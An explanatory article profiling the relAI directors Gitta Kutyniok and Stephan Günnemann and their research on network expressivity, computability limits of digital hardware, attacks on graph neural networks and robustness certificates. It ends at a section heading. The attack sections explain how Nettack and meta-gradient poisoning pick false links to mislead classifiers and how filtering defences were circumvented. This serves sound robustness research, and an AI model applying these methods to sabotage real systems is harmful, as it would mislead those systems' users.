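# Gitta Kutyniok and Stephan Günnemann, directors of relAI, and their research on reliable AI

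## The two directors, their school and the questions they study

Gitta Kutyniok and Stephan Günnemann direct the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI), a graduate school that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU) run together. Kutyniok is a mathematician at LMU. She studies what neural networks (the models behind most current AI) can represent, what digital computers can compute, and how to explain a network's decisions. Günnemann is a computer scientist at TUM. He studies how an attacker can mislead a machine-learning model, how to prove that an attacker cannot, and how a model can estimate its own uncertainty. Both describe their aim as reliability, but they start from different concerns and mostly produce different kinds of evidence.

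### Two careers

Kutyniok came to AI from mathematical analysis. LMU's *Curriculum Vitae of Gitta Kutyniok* records a doctorate in mathematics at Paderborn in 2000, a professorship in applied analysis at Osnabrück from 2008 and the Einstein Chair in Mathematics at TU Berlin from 2011. She worked first on harmonic analysis, which breaks a signal such as an image into simple building blocks, and then on compressed sensing, which can reconstruct a signal from surprisingly few measurements because a few blocks are often enough to represent it. From 2015 she helped coordinate a national research programme on compressed sensing. Her first listed grant involving deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, was for a medical imaging project in 2017. She has held the Bavarian AI Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at LMU since October 2020, and by 2021 she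 was also coordinating a national programme on the theory of deep learning.

Günnemann received his doctorate in computer science from RWTH Aachen in 2012, according to TUM-IAS, the Institute for Advanced Study at TUM. He then spent three years at Carnegie Mellon University, worked for a time as a research scientist at Siemens, set up a research group at TUM in 2015 and became a professor there in 2016. According to TUM, his Data Analytics and Machine Learning group has two core directions, which are the robustness and reliability of learning, and data whose entries are not independent, such as networks and time series. The two directions developed together. Around 2017 the group was publishing on finding clusters in noisy data and anomalies in networks, where the problems are accidental. In 2018 it began studying deliberate attacks, and its paper on attacks against neural networks for graph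 data won the best research paper award at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, TUM reports.

### The school

relAI began as one of 18 proposals to the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), which chose three. LMU's *Reliable knowledge about reliable AI* (2022) put the Munich school's share of federal research money at 13.8 million euros for the years up to 2027. DAAD's *More talented AI specialists for Germany* gives 24 million euros for all three schools, so if the two figures cover the same years, more than half went to Munich. The funding started in July 2022. A year later the school had eight master's students and 20 doctoral candidates, with room for 15 and 10 new ones a year, Kutyniok said in the opening announcement by TUM (2023). The school's teachers and supervisors, whom it calls fellows, come from both universities.

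The two founding directors still appear to lead relAI. Kutyniok's CV, which has entries running into 2025, lists her as director for LMU and Günnemann as director for TUM, and nothing published since points to a change. In *Deep tech needs deep thinking*, Lüber (2026) still described the three schools as DAAD-funded in May 2026, and relAI was admitting new fellows that spring, but neither DAAD nor the universities seem to have announced a renewal by December 2026. The CV gives the school's term as 2022–2028, a year longer than originally announced, without explanation.

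For relAI, reliable AI means AI that meets demands for safety, security, privacy and responsibility, which DAAD's *Zuse School relAI* defines. Safety means designing AI tools so that they cause no harm or danger. Security means making AI systems withstand attacks and information leaks. Privacy covers the protection and confidentiality of data, and responsibility covers ways to build social norms and ethical principles into AI systems. The school pursues these themes in the mathematical and algorithmic foundations of AI and in three fields of application: medicine and healthcare, robotics and interacting systems, and algorithmic decision-making. A further field, learning and instruction, was in preparation when DAAD wrote its more recent presentation, *Konrad Zuse Schools of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence*.

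### Networks, neighbours and attackers

Much of what follows depends on a few technical ideas, and a citation network can illustrate all of them. Such a network is a collection of scientific papers, some of which cite others. A model is given the subjects of some of the papers, such as machine learning or databases, and has to predict the subjects of the rest.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. A neuron takes in numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a constant called the bias and applies a simple function $\rho$:

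$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \rho(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n - b)$$

The usual choice is $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose $x_1$ counts how often a paper uses the word "kernel" and $x_2$ how often it uses "query", with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1. A paper that uses "kernel" three times and "query" once gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. A paper that never uses "kernel" but uses "query" twice gives −3, which becomes 0. So this neuron picks out something like machine-learning vocabulary. A network arranges neurons in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and the last layer produces a score for each subject. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them step by step to shrink the gap between the network's predictions and the known answers. The designers then check the result on papers held back from training.

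A network of this kind processes each paper separately, whereas a graph neural network (GNN) also uses the citations. It treats papers as nodes and citations as edges, and passes information along the edges, so its prediction for a paper depends partly on the paper's neighbours. This usually helps, because papers tend to cite others on the same subject.

Using a paper's neighbours to classify it also means that false citations can change the result without any change to the paper's text. A simplified GNN might score each paper from its text, positive for machine learning and negative for databases, and then average that score with those of its neighbours. Suppose paper A is about machine learning and scores 1, and its three neighbours score 2, 1 and −1. The average is 0.75, so the model classifies A correctly. If someone then adds two false citations linking A to database papers that score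 −2 each, the sum falls from 3 to −1 and the average over six papers is about −0.17, so the model classifies A as a database paper.

The two false citations are an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the data that somebody has chosen to make a model err. Whether such an attack is a concern depends on what an attacker can realistically do. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which lists what the attacker may change (citations, words, the known answers used in training) and how much of it. They also distinguish attacks by timing, calling it evasion when the attacker changes the data given to a finished model and poisoning when the attacker changes the data on which the model trains. In the example, A is exposed under a threat model that allows two changed citations. Under one that allows a single change, A is not exposed, provided that no paper in the network scores below −2,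 because the worst available addition leaves the average at 0.2 and the worst deletion leaves it at about 0.33.

### Two views of reliability

In her *Harvard Data Science Review* column *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, Kutyniok (2025) starts from four failings of current AI. Robots and self-driving cars have had accidents. Hackers can still break into AI systems, for instance in a hospital, and take control of them. Training needs enormous amounts of data, which threatens privacy. Most algorithms are black boxes and often make biased decisions. These failings match relAI's four themes almost one to one.

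Kutyniok's remedy is mathematical theory, and she divides the work by the source of a network's error. The chosen design may be unable to represent the task whatever its weights (expressivity), training may fail to find good weights, or the network may do well on its training data but badly on new data (generalization). These three errors make up the total, so bounding each would bound the whole. Kutyniok wants such guarantees because engineers in other fields take them for granted, and she reports that they now exist in many settings, though often specialized ones. She also wants the methods that explain a network's decisions to be reliable themselves, which she thinks people often forget, and she wants researchers to look harder for fundamental limits. For some problems, no training algorithm on digital hardware can guarantee a given accuracy, so she concludes that truly reliable AI might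 need analog hardware as well.

Kutyniok writes in the essay that the lack of reliability "can only be resolved by a deep mathematical understanding" of how these algorithms train and decide. That seems too strong for two of the four failings. A bound on a network's error will not stop someone from logging into a hospital's server with a stolen password, and it cannot settle whose medical records a company may use. Her argument about the law is better. The EU's AI Act requires explanations of some automated decisions, and she points out that companies will be free to interpret terms like "right to explanation" to suit their business unless those terms have a precise mathematical meaning.

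Günnemann's interview with DAAD, from the school's first months, is less technical and more concerned with use. He argues that people will not want AI in society unless it is secure and reliable. To achieve this, he says, the school pairs research on methods with work in the fields that would use them. He describes mathematicians and computer scientists working with experts in robotics or medicine, doctoral students having supervisors from both sides, and companies trying out the school's methods in the medium term. He was promoting a new school, and the interview gives no test for whether a model is reliable.

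According to the TUM-IAS summary of his research programme, Günnemann studies whether a model's predictions change when somebody slightly perturbs the underlying data, and for safety-critical uses he considers the worst possible perturbation. This question is much narrower than Kutyniok's and easier to make progress on, since one can attack a finished model, or prove it safe from certain attacks, without a theory of why training works. But stability is only part of reliability, since a model that labels every paper a database paper is perfectly stable without being reliable. The two programmes overlap, because Kutyniok also lists robustness in her essay as a topic to study, given that networks often react strongly to small changes in their input.

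### How the research fits the four themes

relAI's public descriptions define the four themes and say that each research area covers all of them. They do not assign either director's papers to a theme, so the matches below are inferences from what the two have published.

The directors' work connects most directly to security, which the school defines as withstanding attacks, because Günnemann develops both attacks and proofs of resistance to them. The connection to safety is less direct. Some of Kutyniok's theorems imply that, for certain problems, no digital algorithm can guarantee an accurate medical image from a given kind of scan. That would matter to a hospital, but the theorems concern mathematical problems, not patients. Both directors also work on models that estimate their own uncertainty. These estimates make a system safer only if someone acts on them, for example by passing a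 doubtful case to a doctor.

Privacy is a small part of the directors' research. Günnemann's group has published on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record can shift a system's output only slightly. One of these papers, on time series forecasting, earned a spotlight at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. He has also co-written work on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Most of his work, however, is on robustness, graphs and uncertainty. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) lists about fifty papers from Kutyniok's group for 2025 and 2026 in *Research Group Gitta Kutyniok*, and none of the titles mention privacy.

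Responsibility is somewhat better covered, mainly by Kutyniok. Her work on explaining decisions belongs here if one accepts that people are owed reasons. Two of her papers from 2025 address law and ethics directly. One, with Holger Boche and Adalbert Fono, treats algorithmic transparency as a mathematical requirement, and the other, written with philosophers, discusses the ethics of analog AI. Günnemann's clearest link to the theme is as a partner in a project on the EU's AI Act for 2025 and 2026, which Kutyniok leads. Bias and fairness, which many people would consider central to responsible AI, are not a main line of work for either of them.

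### Four kinds of evidence

The two directors' results rest on theorems, attacks, certificates and benchmarks, all of which are easy to overinterpret. For example, the successful attack on Paper A, in which two false citations changed its label, shows that this model can fail on this paper when an attacker is allowed two changes. It does not show how many other papers are vulnerable. A failed attack would show even less, because a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

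The calculation for a single changed citation covers every permitted change, including those nobody has thought of trying. It therefore amounts to a small robustness certificate, a proof that no change within the threat model can alter the prediction. The proof no longer applies once a second citation is changed. It would also hold if the model's original prediction were wrong, because a certificate concerns whether the prediction changes, not whether it is correct.

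Whereas a certificate covers one prediction, theorems of the kind Kutyniok proves can cover every network of a certain design, or every algorithm that a digital computer could run. Their conclusions depend on their assumptions. A proof that some network can represent a function does not guarantee that training will find that network, and even if no algorithm solves every instance of a problem, existing software may still handle the instances that hospitals encounter.

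Benchmarks test that practical side, and they provide much of the evidence on explanations and uncertainty estimates. Researchers run the model on a few thousand held-out papers and count how often it is right. This measures average accuracy on papers like those in the test, so a model can label 95 percent of them correctly and still get paper A wrong as soon as somebody adds two citations.

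## Proofs about what neural networks and digital computers can do

Kutyniok has proved theorems about what neural networks can represent and about whether any algorithm can find the right weights. Her results on network size are partly encouraging, and the experiments so far fit them. Her results on digital computers, most of them with Holger Boche, an information theorist at TUM, are largely negative. Their implications for working systems are much less clear.

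### How large a network has to be

In *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from Kutyniok's first years in deep learning, Bölcskei, Grohs and colleagues (2017) linked the size of a network to the complexity of the functions it has to approximate. They measured size by $M$, the number of connections with nonzero weight, and the complexity of a class of functions by the number of bits needed to describe any member of it with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. For many classes this number grows roughly like $\varepsilon^{-1/\gamma}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a simpler class. They proved that the worst error over such a class, for a network with $M$ connections, cannot shrink faster than about $M^{-\gamma}$.

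The proof uses the network as a description of the function. The description lists the connections between neurons and each weight, rounded to a number of digits that grows slowly as the error shrinks. If a network much smaller than the bound worked for every function in the class, this list would be shorter than the shortest possible description, which is a contradiction.

The paper also proves that networks reach this limit for every class that wavelets, shearlets and similar tools from Kutyniok's earlier field represent optimally. One such class is cartoon-like images, which have smooth regions separated by smooth edges. If the regions and edges are twice differentiable, $\gamma$ is 1, so cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many connections.

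The bound assumes that the weights do not grow too fast as the network grows. This matters because an older theorem shows that a three-layer network of fixed size, with a specially built function $\rho$ in its neurons, can approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes. It can do so only because its weights may become enormous, so a statement that a good network exists can mean very little in practice.

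Training may not find the network even if its weights are reasonable, because the proof constructs the network from complete knowledge of the function, whereas a training algorithm has only some examples. Bölcskei and colleagues suggest using the best possible rate as a benchmark for training algorithms. In their experiments, stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, came close to that rate for the functions they tried, but this doesn't guarantee that it will for others.

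A network that is large enough to be accurate may still be too small to be stable. Kutyniok's group studied this in a paper by von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), *The Price of Robustness*. For each input they take the distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. The average of these distances over the data is the classifier's class stability, $S(f)$. Under certain assumptions, a classifier that fits its training data too well must, with high probability, satisfy

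$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{n\,d}},\ \sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of values in each input and $p$ essentially the number of parameters (weights and biases). $K$ is a fixed constant and $c$ describes how the data spread. "Too well" means that the error on the training data is at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest error that any classifier of this design could achieve on new data, so the classifier has fitted some of the noise. When $d$ is large, the first term usually determines the bound. A classifier with about as many parameters as training examples then has a stability of at most order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and avoiding this limit requires about $n \times d$ parameters. The result extends a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke from smooth functions to classifiers,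 whose output jumps from one label to another.

For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs with 3,072 values each, $n \times d$ is about 154 million. This is only a rough guide, because the constants are unknown and real photographs may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The theorem also assumes that the data are concentrated in a particular sense. Points spread evenly over a sphere meet this condition, but nobody has shown that photographs do. Large size is also necessary for stability but does not guarantee it.

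The authors tested the trend by training networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until each network labelled at least 99 percent of the training images correctly. They estimated stability by gradually enlarging the perturbation of each image until the network's label changed. Wider networks were more stable, and stability rose with accuracy on new images. The overall size of the weights was a poor predictor of that accuracy. The trend also appeared in networks whose neurons jump between two values.

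These experiments support the trend more than the threshold. The widest fully connected network on CIFAR-10 had roughly 36 million parameters, well short of 154 million, and such networks classified only about half of the test images correctly. The measured distances may be too large, because an attack can miss a closer image that the network labels differently. Class stability is also an average, so it gives no guarantee for any particular image, unlike a certificate for a single prediction.

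### What a digital computer can compute

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen published the best-known result on the gap between the networks that exist and those that can be trained in *PNAS* in 2022. They proved that for certain problems in image reconstruction, stable and accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can train them. For any accuracy of $10^{-k}$ with $k$ greater than 2, there are well-behaved problems for which every training algorithm fails to reach that accuracy. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) builds on this work and proves a related limit under a different definition of computability.

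A digital computer cannot store most real numbers exactly, so in computability theory a program receives rational approximations $q_1, q_2, \dots$ of the input $x$, where $q_n$ is within $2^{-n}$ of $x$. A function $f$ is Turing-computable if a single program can turn any such sequence for $x$ into a sequence of the same kind for $f(x)$. The program may use unlimited time and memory and read as many approximations as it needs, but it must produce each output approximation after finitely many steps.

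This rules out some very simple tasks. Suppose a program must decide whether $x$ is at least 0. If $x = 0$, every approximation may be 0, and the program has to answer "yes" at some point, say after reading $q_{10}$. If $x = -2^{-12}$, the first ten approximations may also all be 0, because $x$ is closer to 0 than any of their permitted errors. The program then reads the same numbers and wrongly answers "yes". Reading more approximations does not help, because wherever the program stops, some negative numbers are still too close to 0 to detect. A classifier with a sharp boundary is therefore not computable on all real inputs.

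The same difficulty arises in inverse problems, where someone has to reconstruct an object from indirect measurements. In a medical scan, the object is an image $x$ with $N$ pixels, and the scanner delivers $m$ measurements $y = Ax + e$, where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. There are fewer measurements than pixels, so many images fit. A common method called basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values:

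$$\min_x \|x\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|Ax - y\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

The relaxation parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the maximum allowed mismatch with the measurements. A variant, the square-root lasso, minimizes $\lambda\|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2$ and uses $\lambda$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

Boche and colleagues proved that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/4, no digital algorithm can solve basis pursuit for all matrices and measurements of given dimensions. Any such algorithm has a worst-case error of at least 1/4, even if the matrices are bounded and the measurements have size at most 1. For the square-root lasso with a rational $\lambda$ between 0 and 5/4, the worst-case error is at least 1/8. Both bounds are absolute distances, not percentages. On some sets of inputs, the error cannot fall below 1/10 even though the usual measures of sensitivity are at harmless levels. These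 limits apply to every neural network trained on a digital computer, since the computer can also evaluate the network.

An example with two pixels and one measurement shows the difficulty. Let $y = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If $A = (1.001,\ 1)$, the first pixel can fit the measurement with a slightly smaller value than the second, so the solution is about (0.8, 0). If $A = (1,\ 1.001)$, the solution is about (0, 0.8). The solutions stay more than 1.1 apart no matter how close both matrices get to (1, 1). The full proof uses jumps like this to show that a sufficiently accurate algorithm could also solve a problem known to be undecidable, of the same kind as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

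But the example also suggests that the error may matter less than the theorem implies. With $A = (1.001,\ 1)$, the wrong answer (0, 0.8) still fits the measurement within the tolerance, and its sum is only 0.1 percent above the minimum. A doctor should worry that the data don't determine which pixel is bright, but solving the optimization problem exactly would not change that.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the theorem is about a single algorithm that handles every matrix of a given size, so a method tailored to the matrix of a hospital's particular scanner might still exist. Second, ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can easily tell 1.001 from 1. Noise and calibration errors would usually blur the difference long before rounding did.

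The authors write that the limits "may not be connected to today's instabilities". They see their results as a reason for caution but do not question the power of deep learning. They argue that nobody can expect perfectly accurate networks in every situation. They think it highly unlikely, though possible, that a completely new method for inverse problems would escape the limits.

### Classification, training and rounding

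Classification faces the same obstacle because a classifier's output changes abruptly from one label to another. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) show in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* that a classifier is computable only if a program can confirm, for every input in a class, that the input belongs there. This is easy if one class consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other of those between 2 and 3, because the program only has to compare the input with 1.5. But many applications also need a label for "none of the above", which fills the gap between the classes. The classes then touch, and the classifier is no longer computable.

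The paper states this for any two classes at distance zero, which is slightly too broad. The argument only works if the point where the classes meet is a possible input. For example, if 0 can never be an input, a program can separate positive from negative numbers by refining its approximation of the input until the approximation is further from 0 than its maximum error, which always happens eventually.

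The authors prove that for a function like this, no algorithm can sort all inputs exactly into those where a program's approximation is good enough and those where it is not. The program therefore cannot warn its user in exactly the cases where its approximation fails. They conclude that a self-driving car cannot be guaranteed to ask for help whenever computability limits its performance. That holds if the warning must be exact, but a cautious warning is sometimes possible. In the example with the sign of $x$, a program could read $q_{10}$, answer if it is more than $2^{-10}$ away from 0, and otherwise report that it is unsure. It would sometimes be unsure unnecessarily, but it would never be wrong. This works only where a program can estimate how far an input is from the boundary, which may be impossible if the boundary is complicated.

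Training is limited even when a computable network for the task exists. For any training algorithm and any number of examples, there is a network that the algorithm cannot reconstruct exactly, whichever examples from that network it receives. This is because two networks can give almost identical outputs although their weights are far apart. A computable algorithm must respond gradually to small changes in its data, so it cannot switch abruptly from one set of weights to the other.

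Most users don't need exact reconstruction, and the result changes if they accept a small error. The paper describes an algorithm that goes through all networks with rational weights until it finds one that fits the training examples closely enough. The algorithm always finishes, but it is too slow to be practical, and its guarantee covers only the training examples, for which a lookup table would work just as well. If the weights have a known upper limit, the guarantee extends to inputs near each example.

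Quantization, which restricts numbers to a finite grid of values, removes more of the obstacles. Computers can handle whole numbers exactly, and values on a grid with fixed spacing can be treated as whole numbers. On such a grid, an algorithm exists that finds a network matching any set of training examples exactly, provided that some network of the given design does. With suitably chosen examples, it can also recover the original network's behaviour on all inputs. Every classifier on a bounded grid is computable, because a program can store all the answers in a table. However, this method is impractical even for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, for which the table would have about $10^{1888}$ entries.

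But no general algorithm can check whether the rounded problem is faithful to the original. Suppose a program rounds to two decimal places before deciding whether $x$ is at least 0. It turns −0.004 into 0 and answers "yes", which is correct for the rounded problem but wrong for the original. Boche and colleagues prove that when a function is not computable, no algorithm can identify all the inputs where rounding causes an error above a small threshold.

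How much this matters depends on whether the task's true input is digital or physical. If it is a digital photograph, the task is already defined on a grid, so nothing is lost. If it is a physical quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian, rounding adds an error, but so does the sensor, and engineers already allow for such errors with safety margins. Boche and colleagues write that it is "unclear to what degree non-computability limits practical performance". They conclude that strict guarantees are impossible for some continuous problems and that weaker measures, such as statistical testing, will have to be used instead. Neither this paper nor the one on inverse problems attributes an observed failure of a working system to non-computability.

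### Computability as a legal test

In *Mathematical algorithm design for deep learning under societal and judicial constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2025) apply the theory to lawmakers' demands on AI, such as those in the EU's AI Act. They focus on algorithmic transparency, by which they mean that users, operators, legislators and those affected can see which factors determined a decision. They argue that without it, nobody can assign responsibility for a decision or explain it to the person concerned.

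To make this precise, they describe the task as a mathematical function whose inputs are all the factors that ought to matter. An implementation is transparent if nothing else influences the outcome, so on a digital computer the result for $x$ must not depend on which approximations of $x$ the program reads. A transparent digital algorithm for a task therefore exists exactly when the function is Turing-computable. By the earlier theorem, no such algorithm exists for basis pursuit or the square-root lasso in their general form.

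This condition is both too weak and too strict as a test of legal requirements. It is too weak because any ordinary trained network computes some Turing-computable function, and so counts as a transparent implementation of that function even if nobody understands why it decides as it does. The authors accept this and call their condition a minimum requirement. The condition is too strict because the cautious program that sometimes reports being unsure would fail it. For $x = 1.5 \times 2^{-10}$, that program may answer "yes" or "unsure" depending on the approximation it reads. Yet its rule fits into one sentence, and a court would hardly call it opaque.

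The theorem is more useful as a warning to lawmakers. If a regulation literally required a guaranteed correct answer for every real-valued input, then for some tasks no digital system could comply. The theorem does not show that the AI Act requires such a guarantee. The authors also concede that people might adopt AI systems without guarantees if the results were better on average, for instance if self-driving cars reduced accidents. They still expect problems with liability.

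### Hardware beyond the digital computer

Other hardware might avoid the limits of digital computers. Kutyniok and her co-authors study this possibility using the Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine, an idealized computer that stores real numbers exactly, adds and multiplies them without error, and can decide in a single step whether $x$ is at least 0. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok prove in *Inverse problems are solvable on real number signal processing hardware* that such a machine can solve basis pursuit for real-valued data, which no digital computer can do in general.

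The advantage is less clear-cut than the title suggests. A BSS machine cannot compute square roots, so it can solve the square-root lasso only if the mismatch term is squared. For complex-valued data, such as MRI data, the authors replace the sum of absolute values with an approximation, and they have no bound on how far this moves the solution. Even when an algorithm exists, it may take far too long to run.

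It is also unclear whether anyone could build such a machine, since noise in physical components interferes with exact calculation. Even exact calculation might not be enough. Boche and colleagues point out in the transparency paper that essentially the same limits return if the machine receives approximations of real numbers. A scanner's measurements are never exact, so a perfect analog processor attached to it would still not guarantee an accurate image.

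Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the nervous system, is closer to practical use. It often runs spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of continuous values. It is expected mainly to use less energy, because it can process data where it stores them instead of moving them. Whether it would also be more trustworthy is an open question, and the authors write that an analysis with suitable mathematical models is still missing. Some neuromorphic chips are entirely digital, so they have the same computability limits as any other digital computer. The stability bound of von Berg and colleagues also covers spiking networks, so they would still need many parameters.

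The transparency paper also mentions analog quantum simulation as a promising approach that is not yet feasible. Standard quantum computers would not overcome the limits, however fast they became, because a digital computer with enough time and memory can simulate them.

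## Attacks on graph neural networks and guarantees against them

Günnemann's group showed in 2018 that a few false links are enough to make a graph neural network misclassify almost any node an attacker picks. Since then the group has built stronger attacks, partly to test other people's defences, and has developed certificates, which guarantee that a prediction stays the same under several kinds of change.

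### The first attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, an attack on one chosen node. The attacker sees the whole network, every node's attributes (in a citation network, the words each paper uses) and the training labels, but not the model, so Nettack trains a simplified stand-in. It scores each permitted change to a link or word by how far the change pushes the stand-in towards a wrong label, makes the most damaging one, and repeats this until it reaches a limit. The limit is the target's number of links plus two, or five changes for a paper with three links.

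The changes also have to be unnoticeable. People can't compare two networks with thousands of nodes by eye, as they can two images, so Zügner and colleagues set two statistical tests. The first rejects changes that noticeably alter the distribution of links per node. The second allows a new word only if it fits the words already in the paper. With the second test, Nettack added words like "bayesian" to papers on neural networks, instead of "david".

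The experiments used two citation networks, Cora-ML (2,810 papers) and Citeseer (2,110 papers), and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs. After each attack, the researchers trained a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard type of graph neural network, on the altered data. The table shows the percentage of targets that the GCN still labelled correctly.

| Network | No attack | Nettack on the target itself | Nettack through five neighbours | Random false links |
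|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 90 | 1 | 67 | 61 |
| Citeseer | 88 | 2 | 62 | 60 |
| PolBlogs | 93 | 6 | 86 | 36 |

Nettack almost always succeeded when it could change the target directly, but it was much weaker when it could only change the target's neighbours, which is often the more realistic case. The last column suggests that the attack budget was large, since even random links to nodes of other classes did a lot of damage. The test on link numbers covers the whole network, so it does not stop an attacker from giving the target more fake links than genuine ones.

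A year later, Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, tried to lower a model's accuracy on the whole network. The attacker again sees the data but not the model, and may change 5 percent of the links. The changes must pass the same test on link numbers and may not cut off any node. The method treats each link as a setting of the training procedure. It simulates 100 training steps and calculates how the final error would respond to a slight change in each link, a quantity called the meta-gradient. The attacker then adds or removes the link whose change is estimated to raise the error most, and repeats the process.

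With 5 percent of links changed, the GCN's error rate rose from 16.6 to 24.5 percent on Cora-ML, from 28.5 to 34.6 percent on Citeseer and from 6.4 to 22.5 percent on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, this made the GCN less accurate than a simple classifier that ignored the links.

Most of the harm happens during training. In a Cora-ML experiment with 25 percent of links changed, a model trained on the clean network lost only about two points of accuracy when applied to the altered one. A model trained on the altered network classified only about half of the papers correctly, even on the clean network. Someone who discovers the false links after training therefore has to remove them and retrain the model.

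The paper does not fully explain why these links do so much damage. Most of the changes added links between nodes with different labels, but a random attack that followed this pattern raised the error on Cora-ML to only 18 percent.

### Weak tests and large "small" changes

Many researchers responded with defences. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 of these defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* and found that their inventors had almost always tested them against attacks designed for an undefended model. Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic's team picked seven, usually the most cited of each type. They tuned each defence to give it a fair chance, then used full knowledge of how it worked to design an attack against it.

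Some defences were easy to get around. One deletes links between nodes that have little in common, so the attacker can add links between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. A first working attack on it took about half an hour. Another defence keeps only the broad pattern of links in the network. It took three days to break, but its accuracy on Cora-ML then fell below 24 percent with 2 percent of links changed.

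The adapted attacks lowered robustness scores by an average of 40 percent compared with the older attacks. When the attacker targeted the whole network, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. A few defences kept some advantage in some settings. The study did not test adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked examples. Nearly all the experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, because most of the defences were too slow for larger networks.

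The group's second correction concerned its own threat model. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) asked whether a change that counts as small can alter a node's correct class. Nobody can check this reliably on a real network, so they generated artificial ones with 1,000 nodes, two classes and about four links per node, to match Cora, a real citation network. Because they knew the rules that produced each network, they could calculate every node's most likely class before and after a change.

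In one setting, the best possible classifier was right 68.4 percent of the time using only the nodes' attributes and 91.7 percent of the time using the links as well. One false link changed the most likely class of 9.1 percent of the nodes, and three changed it for 46.8 percent. Nettack's budget, which is the node's number of links plus two, was enough to change it for 99.4 percent. A model that keeps its prediction under every attack within that budget would therefore have to ignore the evidence from the altered links.

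Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust when it keeps its prediction although the most likely class has changed. They found over-robustness in every graph neural network they tested. For a GCN in a setting with less informative attributes, it made up 30.3 percent of the robustness measured with a weak attack and 11.4 percent with Nettack. Over-robustness fell, with no loss of accuracy, when the model also used the known labels of other nodes.

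The attacks can still do harm. In the artificial networks, a node has its class before it has any links, so a false link changes only what a reader who trusts the links should conclude, just as a fraudster who adds links to look like an honest customer is still a fraudster. The result shows that Nettack's usual budget is too large to separate good classifiers from bad ones, because even the best classifier that trusts the links would fail. The rankings are less affected. When the attack was strong, the order of the models was the same with or without a correction for over-robustness.

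### Certificates for changed words and links

A defence that withstands current attacks may fail against new ones, so the group also developed certificates. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the group's first, which covers changes to attributes. It looks for the permitted change that most reduces the predicted class's lead over any other class. If the lead stays positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

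Finding this worst case exactly is too slow, because there are too many combinations of words and the neurons turn negative values into zero. The method therefore relaxes the problem by giving the attacker more freedom than any real one has. A word can be partly present, and each neuron's output can vary within a range. Suppose the permitted changes can move a neuron's input anywhere between −1 and 3. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxed problem allows anything up to 0.75, the height of the straight line from (−1, 0) to (3, 3). The relaxed problem is convex, which makes it much easier to solve. It also includes every real attack, so a prediction that survives it is certainly safe.

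For an ordinary GCN and up to 12 changed words, this method certified 54 percent of nodes on Cora-ML, 17 percent on Citeseer and 15 percent on PubMed, a larger citation network. Training the model to keep a positive lead in the worst case raised these shares to 91, 76 and 63 percent and hardly affected accuracy on nodes whose labels the model had not seen.

Guarantees against changed links are harder to obtain, because such changes alter the paths along which information travels. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, obtained them for models based on PageRank, the method that Google originally used to rank web pages. Such a model first scores each node from its own attributes. A node's final score is then an average of these scores over all nodes, weighted by how often a random walk visits each one. The walk starts at the node being scored, follows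 links at random and regularly jumps back to the start.

An attacker redirects this walker by choosing which links to switch on or off at every node, so that the walker spends more time at nodes that favour the wrong class. This is a Markov decision process, a standard type of problem in which one chooses an action in each state to maximise long-run reward. Known algorithms solve it efficiently, so the certificate is exact if the only limit is on the number of changes at each node. When certification fails, the method produces a successful attack.

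Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem much harder, and the method then gives only a bound that may fail to certify some safe predictions. The experiments were also run under the assumption that the attacker could not change a basic set of links connecting the whole network. Training with the certificate raised the share of certified nodes by around 13 percent at the attack strength used in training. The method does not cover an ordinary GCN.

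### Certificates from noisy copies

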